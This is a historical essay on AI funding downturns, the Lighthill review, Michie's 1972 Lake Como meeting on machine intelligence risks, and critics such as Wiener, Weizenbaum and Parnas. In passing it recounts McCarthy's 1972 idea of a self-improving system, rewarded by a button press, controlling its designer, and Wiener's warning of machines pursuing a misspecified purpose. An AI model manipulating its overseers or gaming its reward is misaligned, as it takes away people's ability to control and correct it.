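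Haigh accepts that any slowdown in DARPA's support would have hurt the elite laboratories most. Their researchers and graduates were also the people most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches, which could explain why people in the field remember a winter that does not appear in its membership figures. His evidence establishes that AI did not shrink in the 1970s, but not how much money the leading laboratories lost. The best evidence on that is still the council's statement that they lost little. Nobody has shown that the field as a whole lost both funding and standing in the United States in the 1970s.

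### Federal spending, 1984 to 1988

Better figures exist for the 1980s. The National Research Council reprints estimates of federal spending on AI research from a 1992 study.

| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Same, without Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| Applied research as share of all | 58% | 60% | 68% | 67% | 69% |
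| DARPA's basic research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| Basic research paid for by civilian agencies | 12 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 35 |

Total spending grew about two and a half times in four years, but nearly all the increase came in the first two. From 1986 to 1988 it rose by 9 per cent, hardly more than prices did. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell by 18 per cent in 1988, and civilian agencies made up the difference.

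The shift towards applied research is partly due to bookkeeping, because the government counted all of Strategic Computing as applied. The council calls such categories "somewhat arbitrary and subject to political influence". But the applied share also rose in the rest of the budget, from 22 to 46 per cent. About 60 per cent of the new money for Strategic Computing went to industry rather than universities, and more than 20 of the programme's 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

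The federal government spent more on AI in 1988 than in any of the previous four years, although the second AI winter is usually said to have begun in 1987 and DARPA had already given up its autonomous land vehicle. The bust was therefore commercial at first, and any sharp fall in federal spending came later.

### After 1988

The figures for later years are patchy. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a drop of 37 per cent before adjusting for inflation. The budget also paid for work on microelectronics and software development, and AI's share of the decline is unknown. A separate applied programme, Intelligent Systems and Software, received roughly $60 million in 1995, also for a mix of AI and other work. Neither set of figures is comparable with the totals for 1984 to 1988.

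Haigh's evidence for a "two-decade slump" includes word frequencies in Google's books, where "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s and both became much rarer in the 1990s. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak and was still declining. Haigh also notes that no AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010. In *Between the Booms*, a later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh adds that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

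These measures agree much better than those for the 1970s, but they probably exaggerate the decline in research. Counting a phrase measures how popular a name is, and many people stopped using this one. Companies kept building systems from if-then rules but called them "business logic". Neural network researchers usually called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. Conference attendance also depended on fashion, since the mid-1980s meetings had attracted crowds of business people as well as researchers.

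Some activity did not decline. Haigh has found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left the subject in large numbers. In 1991 the ACM and its partner society made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should study, though for only nine lecture hours. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to the National Research Council, the number of AI-related patents that the United States issued each year rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Changes in the rules on patenting algorithms caused some of that rise. Even expert systems survived on a smaller scale, with a North American market of roughly $250 million a year in the late 1990s.

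The second downturn was therefore a real bust in business, publicity and the reputation of the term "artificial intelligence", but it was milder in teaching and research.

### How far broken promises explain the downturns

Disappointed promises can explain at most the loss of particular projects in the 1970s. SRI's robot research is the most likely case, because the council says that its sponsor's expectations changed and exposed it to criticism despite real achievements. The speech programme is a doubtful case, since its researchers had arguably met the modest target they set. Carnegie Mellon and MIT kept most of their money, although Simon, Newell and Minsky worked there and had made some of the boldest forecasts. If sponsors had been punishing overpromising in general, those two universities should have suffered most. The new demand for military relevance came from ARPA's change of direction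 in 1967 and from the politics of the Vietnam War, and it applied equally to fields that had promised nothing spectacular.

Broken promises contributed more to the commercial collapse of the late 1980s, because most customers still depended on scarce specialists after buying expert systems. But broken promises do not explain why the companies that made Lisp computers failed, since cheaper workstations would have taken their market even if every expert system had worked as advertised.

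The causes of the federal retreat are harder to separate. Deficit reduction had cut into Strategic Computing's funding in 1985, before anyone could know whether its vehicles would work. In the 1990s the whole defence budget shrank in real terms after the end of the Cold War, so some decline in DARPA's computing research was likely however well AI performed. But general cuts do not explain why DARPA moved its remaining effort from AI to high performance computing. The National Research Council attributes that partly to contractors' trouble in meeting the programme's most visible milestones, which is the closest the evidence comes to showing that a sponsor withdrew over unkept promises. Even then, DARPA kept funding its speech researchers, who had also accepted ambitious targets, into the late 1990s as their systems improved.

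## Britain in 1972: a funding review and a private meeting on the dangers of machine intelligence

In the first half of 1972, James Lighthill was reviewing AI for the Science Research Council, which funded Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh University. At the same time, Michie was defending the laboratory and organising a private meeting on the dangers of his research. Papers from both episodes survive in British and American archives, so historians can examine whether a threat to researchers' funding changed what they said about risk.

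### Lighthill's three categories

Brian Flowers, who chaired the council, wrote to Lighthill in September 1971. Lighthill was an authority on fluid flow and held a famous mathematics chair at Cambridge, but he had never worked on AI. Lighthill spent 39 days on the review and charged £491.40, according to *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a study based on the Lighthill and Michie papers.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) sorted the field by its aims. Category A, "Advanced Automation", covered machines that would replace people in specific jobs, such as reading print or assembling products. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system, including psychological theories of memory and language. The B in Category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". By a robot Lighthill meant any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing useful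 work, so both a chess program and a mechanical hand that stacked coloured blocks counted as robots.

He argued that A and C each had clear aims and natural partners, A in engineering and C in biology. They belonged to a single field only if work in category B produced useful results for both, and he concluded that it did not. He could therefore approve of much that AI researchers did while rejecting AI as a field. He predicted that over the next 25 years A and C would gradually move into their neighbouring fields and funding for B would shrink.

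Lighthill presented his evidence in a long section on "past disappointments". Researchers who had entered the field around 1950 or 1960 told him that their hopes were very far from fulfilled. He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion, which made general methods fail as soon as a problem grew. The programs that worked did so because people had built detailed knowledge of one subject into them. Meanwhile, conventional engineering had produced an automatic landing system for aircraft with a failure rate below one in ten million. After 25 years of effort, the best chess programs played at the level of a good county club member.

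Lighthill thought it fair to judge robot research by its early promises, even though some researchers now admitted that they had been naive, because others were still making "wild predictions". Respected scientists had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He added that some publicised claims went further than most researchers believed, and that their failure embarrassed other researchers. Lighthill was advising a sponsor, and he cited inflated forecasts in writing at the time as a reason for distrust, which makes this a clearer case than anything in the American records of the 1970s.

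He also wrote that where military agencies paid for AI, scientists commonly "close their ranks" and avoid disagreeing in public, hoping to increase total funding. He gave no example, and in his own review he argued for the opposite practice. If he was right, this funder pressure would have meant that sponsors heard fewer doubts than researchers had.

Lighthill wrote almost nothing about danger. He came closest when he remarked that it would always be hard to establish that a planning program's decisions were acceptable, which could have led to a warning about unreliable programs. He reported a general view that learning systems with broad knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century. An official who accepted that view had little reason to fear machines escaping control, though this is inferred from the text rather than from a recorded reaction.

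### How independent the review was

Flowers presented the review as an outsider's opinion, but Agar found that the council had given it "a preliminary steer". The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), a retelling, calls this "quite a strong steer" and links it to worry about costs. Edinburgh was then pressing for an expensive American computer, according to the introduction to *Lighthill Report*, Chilton Computing's online copy of the published papers.

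Thomas Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM, saying that the council commissioned the report "with the specific intent" of justifying the withdrawal of Michie's funding. Some of the circumstances fit this claim. Michie (1990) points out in *Lighthill 17 years on* that the council's own computing committee had already reviewed the subject and picked out machine intelligence for increased support. Flowers, the council's chairman, read that review in draft and then personally commissioned Lighthill. If Flowers wanted to cut Michie's laboratory against the committee's advice, he would have needed a report like Lighthill's.

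A chairman might have done the same merely because he distrusted a panel of computer scientists recommending more money for computer science. Lighthill also did not need instructions to reach his conclusion. Agar shows that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and category B was bound to do badly by that standard. Anyone who knew his views could influence the verdict by choosing him.

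In November 1982 Lighthill wrote with satisfaction to John Kingman, who then headed the council, that the atmosphere his report created had let Edinburgh's main AI work proceed well "while Michie moved to the sidelines". The letter is better evidence of how Lighthill saw the report's effect ten years later than of what Flowers intended in 1971. The published survey doesn't settle what Flowers intended either, because Lighthill or the council removed every specific comment on British research before printing it. The steer is well established, but Haigh's account of its purpose, though plausible, goes beyond what the evidence establishes.

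Michie had also made enemies for reasons unrelated to failed forecasts. Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who found that Edinburgh's AI groups annoyed other departments by attracting talent and publicity while doing little teaching. Lighthill told Kingman that difficulties at Edinburgh had driven out two of Michie's senior colleagues, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins.

### The replies

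The council published the survey in 1973 with comments from four scientists, one of them Michie. He complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans. Their names were on the list of people who had helped, but only because Lighthill had read their work. Michie also rejected the label "building robots". In his view a robot was test equipment, like a wind tunnel. He argued that the theory of aerodynamics, rather than the wind tunnel, connects aircraft design with the study of bird flight. AI's equivalent would be a theory of intelligence, still at a primitive stage, that applied to both machines and brains. He ended by asking for the American computers.

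Michie was attacking categories that resembled his own. Agar notes that in a report on British computing in 1964, Michie had drawn the field as a dumb-bell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a "bridge" between them marked with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his categories from Michie's drawing, directly or indirectly.

Michie's testimony about Lighthill's visit to Edinburgh is less reliable. His 1973 reply implies that Lighthill never asked to see the experimental robotics. In 1990 Michie wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot but did not want anyone to operate or explain it. Both accounts make Lighthill look careless, but they are hard to reconcile.

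John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in a journal with *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He objected that the three categories had no place for AI's main scientific work, the study of how to represent information and solve problems whether the solver is a person or a machine. Playing chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". In an earlier draft, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), McCarthy suggested that the classification might play "a tactical role" in justifying an end to robotics research. He reasoned that a sponsor ought to pursue AI's scientific questions at some level if it had any of its own, but could drop the field if it was only a means to other ends. The published review omitted this suggestion.

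He did publish a section headed "Did We Deserve It?", in which he conceded that faith in general problem-solving schemes, including Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, had led their inventors to publish predictions that failed. He treated these as honest mistakes, since the goals might have been met if the schemes had been as good as their inventors believed. But he said it would be "a great relief" to other researchers if such people expressed their hopes more cautiously. One of the field's founders thus agreed with Lighthill that a few colleagues' forecasts had hurt everyone, though he thought the rest of Lighthill's case was mistaken.

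McCarthy and Lighthill met in a debate at the Royal Institution in London, which the BBC filmed. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalled arguing that slow progress was no reason to abandon a science, since people had studied turbulence in fluids for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, who studied turbulence himself, replied that it was time to give up on it. McCarthy was "completely floored", and regretted that the BBC cut the exchange, because he thought it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. This is one side's memory of an unbroadcast remark, but it is consistent with Agar's account of Lighthill's principles.

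### The effect on money

The council ended support for FREDDY, Edinburgh's experimental robot, in February 1973. By Michie's dating, this was two months before the council published Lighthill's survey. Officials therefore acted before the public controversy, on a document that had circulated privately for months.

Michie said that what followed was a "wholesale shut-down" and that trained researchers left the country en masse. Lighthill told Kingman that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. Each man had a reputation to protect, and neither supported his claim with accounts. In 1982 two Cambridge scientists, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, reviewed the subject for the council and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with a laboratory that had flourished for a decade, especially as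 Needham had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973. Chilton Computing's version falls between Michie's and Lighthill's. It says that British research continued, but that the academic establishment and the council lost confidence in it for almost ten years.

That loss of confidence affected what researchers could call their work. When the government's Alvey programme brought new money in the 1980s, its officials spoke of "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". Michie believed they avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because Lighthill had discredited it.

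American researchers objected to the report. In May 1973 Nils Nilsson of SRI and ten others from four institutions wrote to Flowers, and Charles Rosen, who had led the Shakey project, wrote two weeks later. There is little sign that the report hurt them much. McCarthy did not think it had done much harm "except to the British competitive position". He blamed the Mansfield Amendment for the American turn to short-range projects, but his complaint was more about the kind of research ARPA funded than about the amount.

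### Ten men at Lake Como

Michie had been planning his meeting since August 1970. He persuaded the Rockefeller Foundation, which had also paid for the Dartmouth workshop, to host it at the Villa Serbelloni, its conference centre on Lake Como, from 11 to 15 June 1972. Powell (2023) gives the fullest account in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, using the foundation's files and Michie's papers.

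The ten participants were Michie and McCarthy; Cordell Green of Stanford; Alan Robinson of Syracuse University; Peter Landin of Queen Mary College, London; Robert Taylor, who had spent five years at ARPA, and Daniel Bobrow, both of Xerox; Peter Will of IBM; Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric; and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also came. Michie insisted she was a genuine member of the conference, but the villa's director, William Olson, grouped her with the other wives as "non-conferees", and Green's record of the discussion leaves her out. Olson thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

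To win the foundation's support, Michie had sent it a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory called "Social implications of intelligent machines". Gregory argued that important effects of a technology often start unnoticed. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the people who lived there fell ill. He also imagined a machine judge and argued that measuring outcomes could not settle whether to have one, because the question was moral.

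Michie gave the participants a questionnaire on the first and last days of the meeting. They estimated when machines would match adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, and said whether they saw a significant risk of an eventual "take-over". He later put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists.

Green's unpublished outline lists the dangers they discussed. People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control "through inability to understand complex systems". Automatic systems running cities might disregard human values. Machine intelligence might provide "aids for political megalomaniacs", or help a democratic majority to detect, persuade and coerce dissenters. Countries might enter "international cut-throat competition". Most of these are warnings from capability, since a machine that detects or persuades badly is little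 use to a tyrant. Loss of control could be either kind, because people can fail to understand a system whether it works well or badly.

The group discussed some remedies. Governments might monitor access to large databases, and researchers might write programs to understand other programs. Nobody proposed limits on the research itself. All ten signed a statement saying that increasingly important social consequences could already be seen, but that machine intelligence would need more time to develop "to any significant degree".

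### Whether "too early" was sincere

Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early for such speculation "disingenuous", because the participants speculated freely. She attributes the claim to fear for funding, mainly on Michie's part, and to faith that AI would solve the problems it created, mainly on McCarthy's.

Her argument about Michie rests on how the plan for the meeting changed. In April 1971 he told the foundation that it would consider "possible threats to man", including unemployment, damage to people's view of their own intellect, and military dangers, and that he meant to call it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By June 1972 the title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and Green's outline balanced the dangers with benefits such as aids for artists and an "overwhelming" contribution to science. Lighthill had begun his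 review between those dates, and a researcher who expects a hostile report on the usefulness of his work has an obvious reason to talk about benefits.

The dates allow this explanation but do not favour it strongly.

| Date | The review | The meeting |
|---|---|---|
| April 1971 | | Michie plans to discuss threats, under the title "responsibility" |
| June 1971 | | The foundation's advisers assess the plan from Gregory's paper on "social implications" |
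| September 1971 | Flowers writes to Lighthill | |
| February 1972 | Michie writes that Lighthill should "be for us" or "get with it" | |
| April 1972 | Flowers and Lighthill exchange letters on the review | McCarthy sends Michie his doubts about meeting |
| June 1972 | The council's own committee recommends more support for machine intelligence | The ten men meet |
| August 1972 | Michie writes "On first looking into Lighthill's 'Artificial Intelligence'" | |
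| February 1973 | The council ends support for FREDDY | *Nature* prints Michie's ideas on safeguards |

Michie may simply have borrowed the word "implications" from the title of Gregory's paper, which the foundation had before Flowers wrote to Lighthill. Powell also writes that when Michie set the final agenda, he knew the report would soon move money away from his research. The February letter she quotes shows defiance and perhaps some hope of winning Lighthill over. The title of Michie's August critique suggests he first read the report after the meeting. Until then he had reason for hope as well as fear, because the council's committee was on his side.

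The reassuring statement would also have been an odd way for Michie to protect his grant, because the statement went to the Rockefeller Foundation, and the sponsor threatening him was the Science Research Council. A British review could hardly hurt most of the other signatories, who worked for American universities or for companies, or Balfour, who worked for a bank. Yet Balfour too doubted that "the time is yet right". As organiser, Michie could still have passed on his own anxieties, and American researchers had their own budget worries after 1969. But fear of Lighthill's review cannot explain the whole group's caution.

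McCarthy gave his reasons in a letter to Michie of 21 April 1972. He wrote on Stanford letterhead, having moved there by 1963, though Powell lists him at MIT. McCarthy (1972) thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way. He thought this might take five years or five hundred, because the fundamental problems had probably not been identified. He wrote that a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. He doubted that machines would develop a desire for power, because someone would have to take the trouble to program it into them.

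He did see one danger. If researchers built a system that improved itself in ways they did not understand, and rewarded it whenever its designer pressed a button, the system might be able to control the designer more easily than please him. He considered existing attempts "too primitive to be dangerous". He concluded that policy on human-level AI could wait, because anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it would know far more about the consequences. People could also ask the machine which policy would be best. He suspected that the participants at the meeting would "just waste each other's time".

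McCarthy never mentions funding in the letter. That alone proves little, because people seldom write down such motives, and he had a general interest in seeing AI research continue. But he was writing privately to a friend who would have sympathised with worries about money, and his reasons form a coherent argument. He still held to part of that argument in 1990, long after the Lighthill affair, when he put human-level AI between five and 500 years away.

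The letter also weakens the charge of insincerity. Powell quotes McCarthy as saying that it was "too early to speculate", but she takes those words from a 2016 book by Margaret Boden, and she rejects Boden's claim on the same page that McCarthy refused to attend. At the time, he wrote that policy could wait. A person can consistently describe possible dangers and think it premature to legislate about them. In its signed statement, the group likewise acknowledged consequences but postponed action.

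McCarthy's argument may have been sincere, but it was poor. If human-level AI might be five years away, waiting until somebody had built it would leave little time to prepare. Asking an intelligent machine for advice about its own use is safe only if the machine is not trying to control the person who asks, a possibility McCarthy had raised a few lines earlier.

Other researchers gave public warnings while the council was deciding what to fund. Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) recommended ways of auditing computer programs and teaching people to use intelligent systems. The article, based on lectures he gave in London the previous November, appeared in *Nature* in the month he lost FREDDY. In his comment on Lighthill's survey, Longuet-Higgins used a warning to argue for the research Lighthill wanted to cut. He feared that if automation developed without the scientific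 study of thought, it was likely to "inflict multiple injuries on human society". A threat to funding can therefore encourage researchers to give warnings, if the remedy is more research of the kind they do.

### Michie's attempts to continue

The Serbelloni papers record five days of talk among ten people, most of them colleagues Michie had chosen. Powell says more research is needed on how money and conviction affected each of them. Later events also help test Michie's motives. If he had been cautious mainly because he feared for his grant, we would expect him to have dropped such an awkward subject once the council turned against him.

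Instead, in 1973 he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour had told him that the others showed "rather little support" for it. He tried to hold another conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money or participants. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and sometime before 1984 he proposed an Edinburgh course that included the social aspects of AI.

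By the mid-1970s, according to Powell, Michie was frustrated with his colleagues and writing mostly to Balfour. He separated the Spetsai plan from his regular AI workshops and invited people from outside the field, including the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and Shirley Williams, a Labour cabinet minister. He did not turn against AI, however, and when in 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT attacked the profession's indifference to its effects, Michie called the attack "demagogy".

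Michie had chosen the subject in 1970, when his laboratory was prospering, so lost funding does not explain his initial interest. It may help explain his persistence, since by 1973 he had reason to look for new sponsors and less to lose. The colleagues who lost interest were mostly people whose funding Lighthill could not affect. McCarthy's view that the danger was distant explains their indifference better than the fate of Michie's Edinburgh laboratory does.

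## Warnings that believed the promises and warnings that doubted them

According to Powell, the papers Michie chose for the Lake Como meeting included Jack Good's 1966 article on an "ultraintelligent" machine, which raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant. He also chose a 1972 essay by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT on how computers affect people's image of themselves. He left out a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, also of MIT, on machines that pursue the wrong purpose. Good's danger would arise only if machines became far more capable than people. Wiener's and Weizenbaum's warnings did not depend on that assumption, so AI's broken promises damaged them less.

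### Wiener and the wrong purpose

Wiener had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War but refused military work afterwards, so he had no military sponsor to please when he wrote about machines and war. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed past games, changed the weight it gave to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours.

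Wiener argued that people could in principle understand such a machine, but perhaps not until it had finished its task. To stop a harmful process, a person must both notice it in time and have the power to act. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

His military example had higher stakes. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to provide the training would probably wipe out humanity. Programmers would have to use war games instead, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice national survival. He concluded that people should make sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, "and not merely a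 colorful imitation of it".

Wiener based his warning on what machines could do, but he assumed only modest capabilities. He wrote that machines could outperform people at particular tasks without being more intelligent, and he expected the brain to stay superior at some level for a long time. Friends in the field had told him that machines would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make any such prediction himself, so the failure of the early chess forecasts did not weaken his argument.

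Wiener's predictions about jobs were easier to refute. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he expected "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. In an old news report that the blog Afflictor reprinted, he gave the new machines 10 or 20 years "to come into their own", unless war or political upheaval intervened. Millions of Americans still did repetitive factory work in 1970.

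Michie was planning his meeting while his laboratory still had its funding, so a bust cannot explain why he overlooked the 1960 article. Later busts did not cause the article to be forgotten, either. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, remarks on how closely parts of the article resemble recent arguments about AI risk.

### The alarm over jobs

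Far more people worried about jobs than shared Wiener's concern about purposes. A Labor Department bibliography on the effects of automation listed more than 800 publications from 1956 to 1963, according to Garvey, and President Kennedy called technological unemployment the major domestic challenge of the 1960s. In March 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that cybernation was breaking the link between work and income, and that the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income. Later that year Johnson set up a national commission on technology, automation and economic progress.

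The bibliography shows how much attention the subject received, but not how many of the writers were afraid. Garvey's case that broken promises ended the alarm is thin. He cites histories of AI and computing for the funding cuts that he says followed, but offers no evidence that the public changed its mind because of the broken promises.

The order of events favours other explanations. American unemployment averaged 6.7 per cent in 1961, 5.2 per cent in 1964 and 3.8 per cent in 1966. In February 1966 the commission reported that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and it blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years mainly on weak demand. Simon and Newell's ten years did not run out until November 1967. By then the people who feared mass unemployment could no longer cite a high unemployment rate as their best evidence, and an official inquiry had rejected their explanation for the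 earlier rate.

The commission based this conclusion on the argument that demand could grow fast enough to re-employ people whom machines displaced, not on any failure of AI. It still took the problem seriously, and recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could not find other work. Factories and offices were installing automatic equipment and computers throughout the decade, so much of the machinery behind the alarm had arrived as promised.

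Garvey may be right about part of the alarm. Anyone who expected machines to take over every kind of thinking had reason to relax when no such machines appeared. Testimony from a signatory of the memorandum that AI's failures had led them to drop the fear would be better evidence. Without it, low unemployment and the commission's report explain the change at least as well.

### Weizenbaum's objections

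Weizenbaum's most important objections to AI did not depend on whether the machines worked, though he is often grouped with the people who doubted the field's claims. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. It understood nothing, yet some people confided in it. Their reaction moved him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), according to Diana ben-Aaron's 1985 interview, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*.

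ELIZA's users had trusted a program that could not do what they imagined, which gave Joseph Weizenbaum reason to warn about unreliable programs. But when he discussed ARPA's speech-understanding research in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he considered what would happen if it succeeded. He expected that only governments and perhaps a few very large companies could afford machines that understood speech. He thought such machines would make it much easier to listen in on conversations, and that the Pentagon wanted them as a step towards an automated battlefield. ARPA closed the programme that year, which made this danger less urgent but did not show that Weizenbaum was wrong about it.

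He objected to handing judgement to machines on moral grounds. He argued that even if a computer could reach the decisions of a judge or a psychiatrist, people ought not to give it those tasks, because they require human understanding and respect. The success or failure of a demonstration would not be evidence for or against that view.

AI researchers attacked the book in reviews, and Powell counts many of the Lake Como participants among its critics. Weizenbaum had already criticised one of their assumptions in his 1972 essay. He complained that the typical article on computers and society advised the public to rely on computer scientists for protection.

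### Strategic Computing and false alarms

By 1985 Weizenbaum was calling the computer "the beating heart" of virtually every modern military system. Other computer scientists had begun to organise over the same concern. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which formed in the early 1980s out of worry about nuclear war. Their assessment of DARPA's Strategic Computing plan appeared in February 1985, and the magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted it that spring.

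They objected that DARPA's argument was circular, though they did not question "the power of AI as a new and important technology". In their summary, faster battles forced commanders to rely on computers, but existing computers could not cope with the unexpected. Commanders therefore had to rely on people, who could not cope without computers, so the country needed more powerful computers. The three critics replied that reliable decisions might be impossible in such conditions, whether people or computers made them.

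American missile-warning systems had already given false alarms, one after a moonrise and another after a flock of geese. Others occurred when a failing chip inserted numbers into a message about how many missiles were on their way, and when an operator mounted a training tape on the wrong drive. Each time, people with common sense found the mistake before anyone launched a counterattack.

The critics doubted that programmers could supply that common sense. Someone who gives a friend directions to a house does not list every fallen tree or flat tyre that might interfere, because the friend can draw on a lifetime of experience. Programmers cannot write all of that experience down as rules, because nobody knows in advance which part will matter. The critics concluded that existing expert systems had less common sense than a small child.

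They also used AI's failures as evidence. They wrote that the field's "growing appetite for research funding" had led researchers to make promises they could not easily keep, such as the fully automatic translation that many people had expected in the 1950s. They attributed this to naivety, unwarranted optimism and a common tendency to exaggerate in proposals. They named no proposal, so their account is an informed opinion about funder pressure, not a documented case of it.

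Their evidence that officials had believed the claims was more specific. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, a panel including Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, said that a system defending against missiles in their first minutes of flight might have to fire on a computer's decision, without waiting for the White House. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the President made a mistake. "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake," Cooper answered. Biden said Cooper had convinced him that Cooper should not be running the programme.

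British specialists gave a similar warning in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*. Their "professional opinion" was that expert systems could not play the part planners intended for them, and that the results of overestimating them could be "exceedingly dangerous". In both articles, overpromising was part of the danger, because people trust a machine with more when its abilities have been exaggerated.

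### Why Parnas resigned

The hearing concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's March 1983 plan to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The SDI office asked a panel of computer scientists how computers could manage the battle, and paid them $1,000 a day, as The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported. David Parnas, an authority on software who had advised the Navy since the early 1970s, resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985. He had never objected to military research, so he was hard to dismiss as an opponent of weapons in general.

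Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in the load or signal produces a small change in the result, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. Software can behave very differently after a tiny change. To take an invented example, a program that makes 100 independent yes-or-no decisions can run in about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> ways, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

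Large programs become usable because people run them, find the mistakes and correct them. Parnas knew of programmers who travelled by helicopter to Navy ships to make repairs, and of debugging notes found on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. But the designers of a missile defence could not know how enemy warheads and decoys would behave, or which of their own sensors and weapons would survive. They could not test the whole system under realistic conditions, and the war would be over before anyone could correct a program. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect twenty years of research to change that.

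One of his eight essays was about AI. He had seen excellent programs that solved problems once thought to need intelligence, but they used ordinary scientific methods. He distrusted the approach behind expert systems. The experts' rules were inconsistent and incomplete, and programmers added a new rule for each case the old ones missed, until nobody could predict what the program would do. When he examined such work closely, he found a program that handled the obvious cases spectacularly and left the rest for future researchers, and he wrote that often "the improved program never appears".

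Missile defence presented a further difficulty. An expert system is built from what human experts know, and nobody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so there was no expert to interview.

Parnas's case therefore drew partly on AI's disappointments but did not depend on them, since most of it applied to any large program that has to work the first time. In December 1985 he told a congressional committee that the country could not trust the software (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

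### Colleagues who doubted and stayed

The last essay is direct testimony about funder pressure. Parnas wrote that several people had told him they knew the software could not be built, but wanted the project to continue because it "might fund some good research". He asked whether that was honest when the public was paying because of the hope officials had offered. He also noted that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued.

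Parnas gave a fuller account two years later in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview with *Peace Magazine*. He recalled scientists who knew that Reagan's version of SDI was not real but told him "it is good for my laboratory". Old friends had written to him that any way of getting more money for their research was legitimate. He thought they said so without embarrassment because everyone around them took it for granted.

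These colleagues only had to keep their doubts private while officials made the inflated forecasts. Lighthill had claimed in 1972, without giving an example, that scientists with military funding avoid disagreeing in public. Parnas gave examples, though he named nobody. He had also seen professionals take approaches they thought unwise because a customer wanted them, while customers took positions they did not understand because they thought the contractors believed in those positions. Each side can then treat the other's apparent confidence as evidence.

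Parnas was campaigning against SDI when he said these things, and we have only his side of the conversations with his colleagues. But he had nothing obvious to gain by inventing them, and his description matches the reaction of the participant who called Strategic Computing a success because "we've got the money". The consequences of speaking out may have been milder than people feared. Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts at once, but he did not. A younger researcher who depended on the SDI office might have fared worse.

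### The defenders' replies

Other scientists told the Los Angeles Times, in *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, that Parnas had been too hasty, because the panel existed to explore such problems and try to solve them. John McCarthy went further in two drafts that summer. In *Statement on SDI* (1985), he denied that computer science has any principle limiting the size of reliable programs. He feared that colleagues had exaggerated the relevance of their expertise to help the campaign against SDI.

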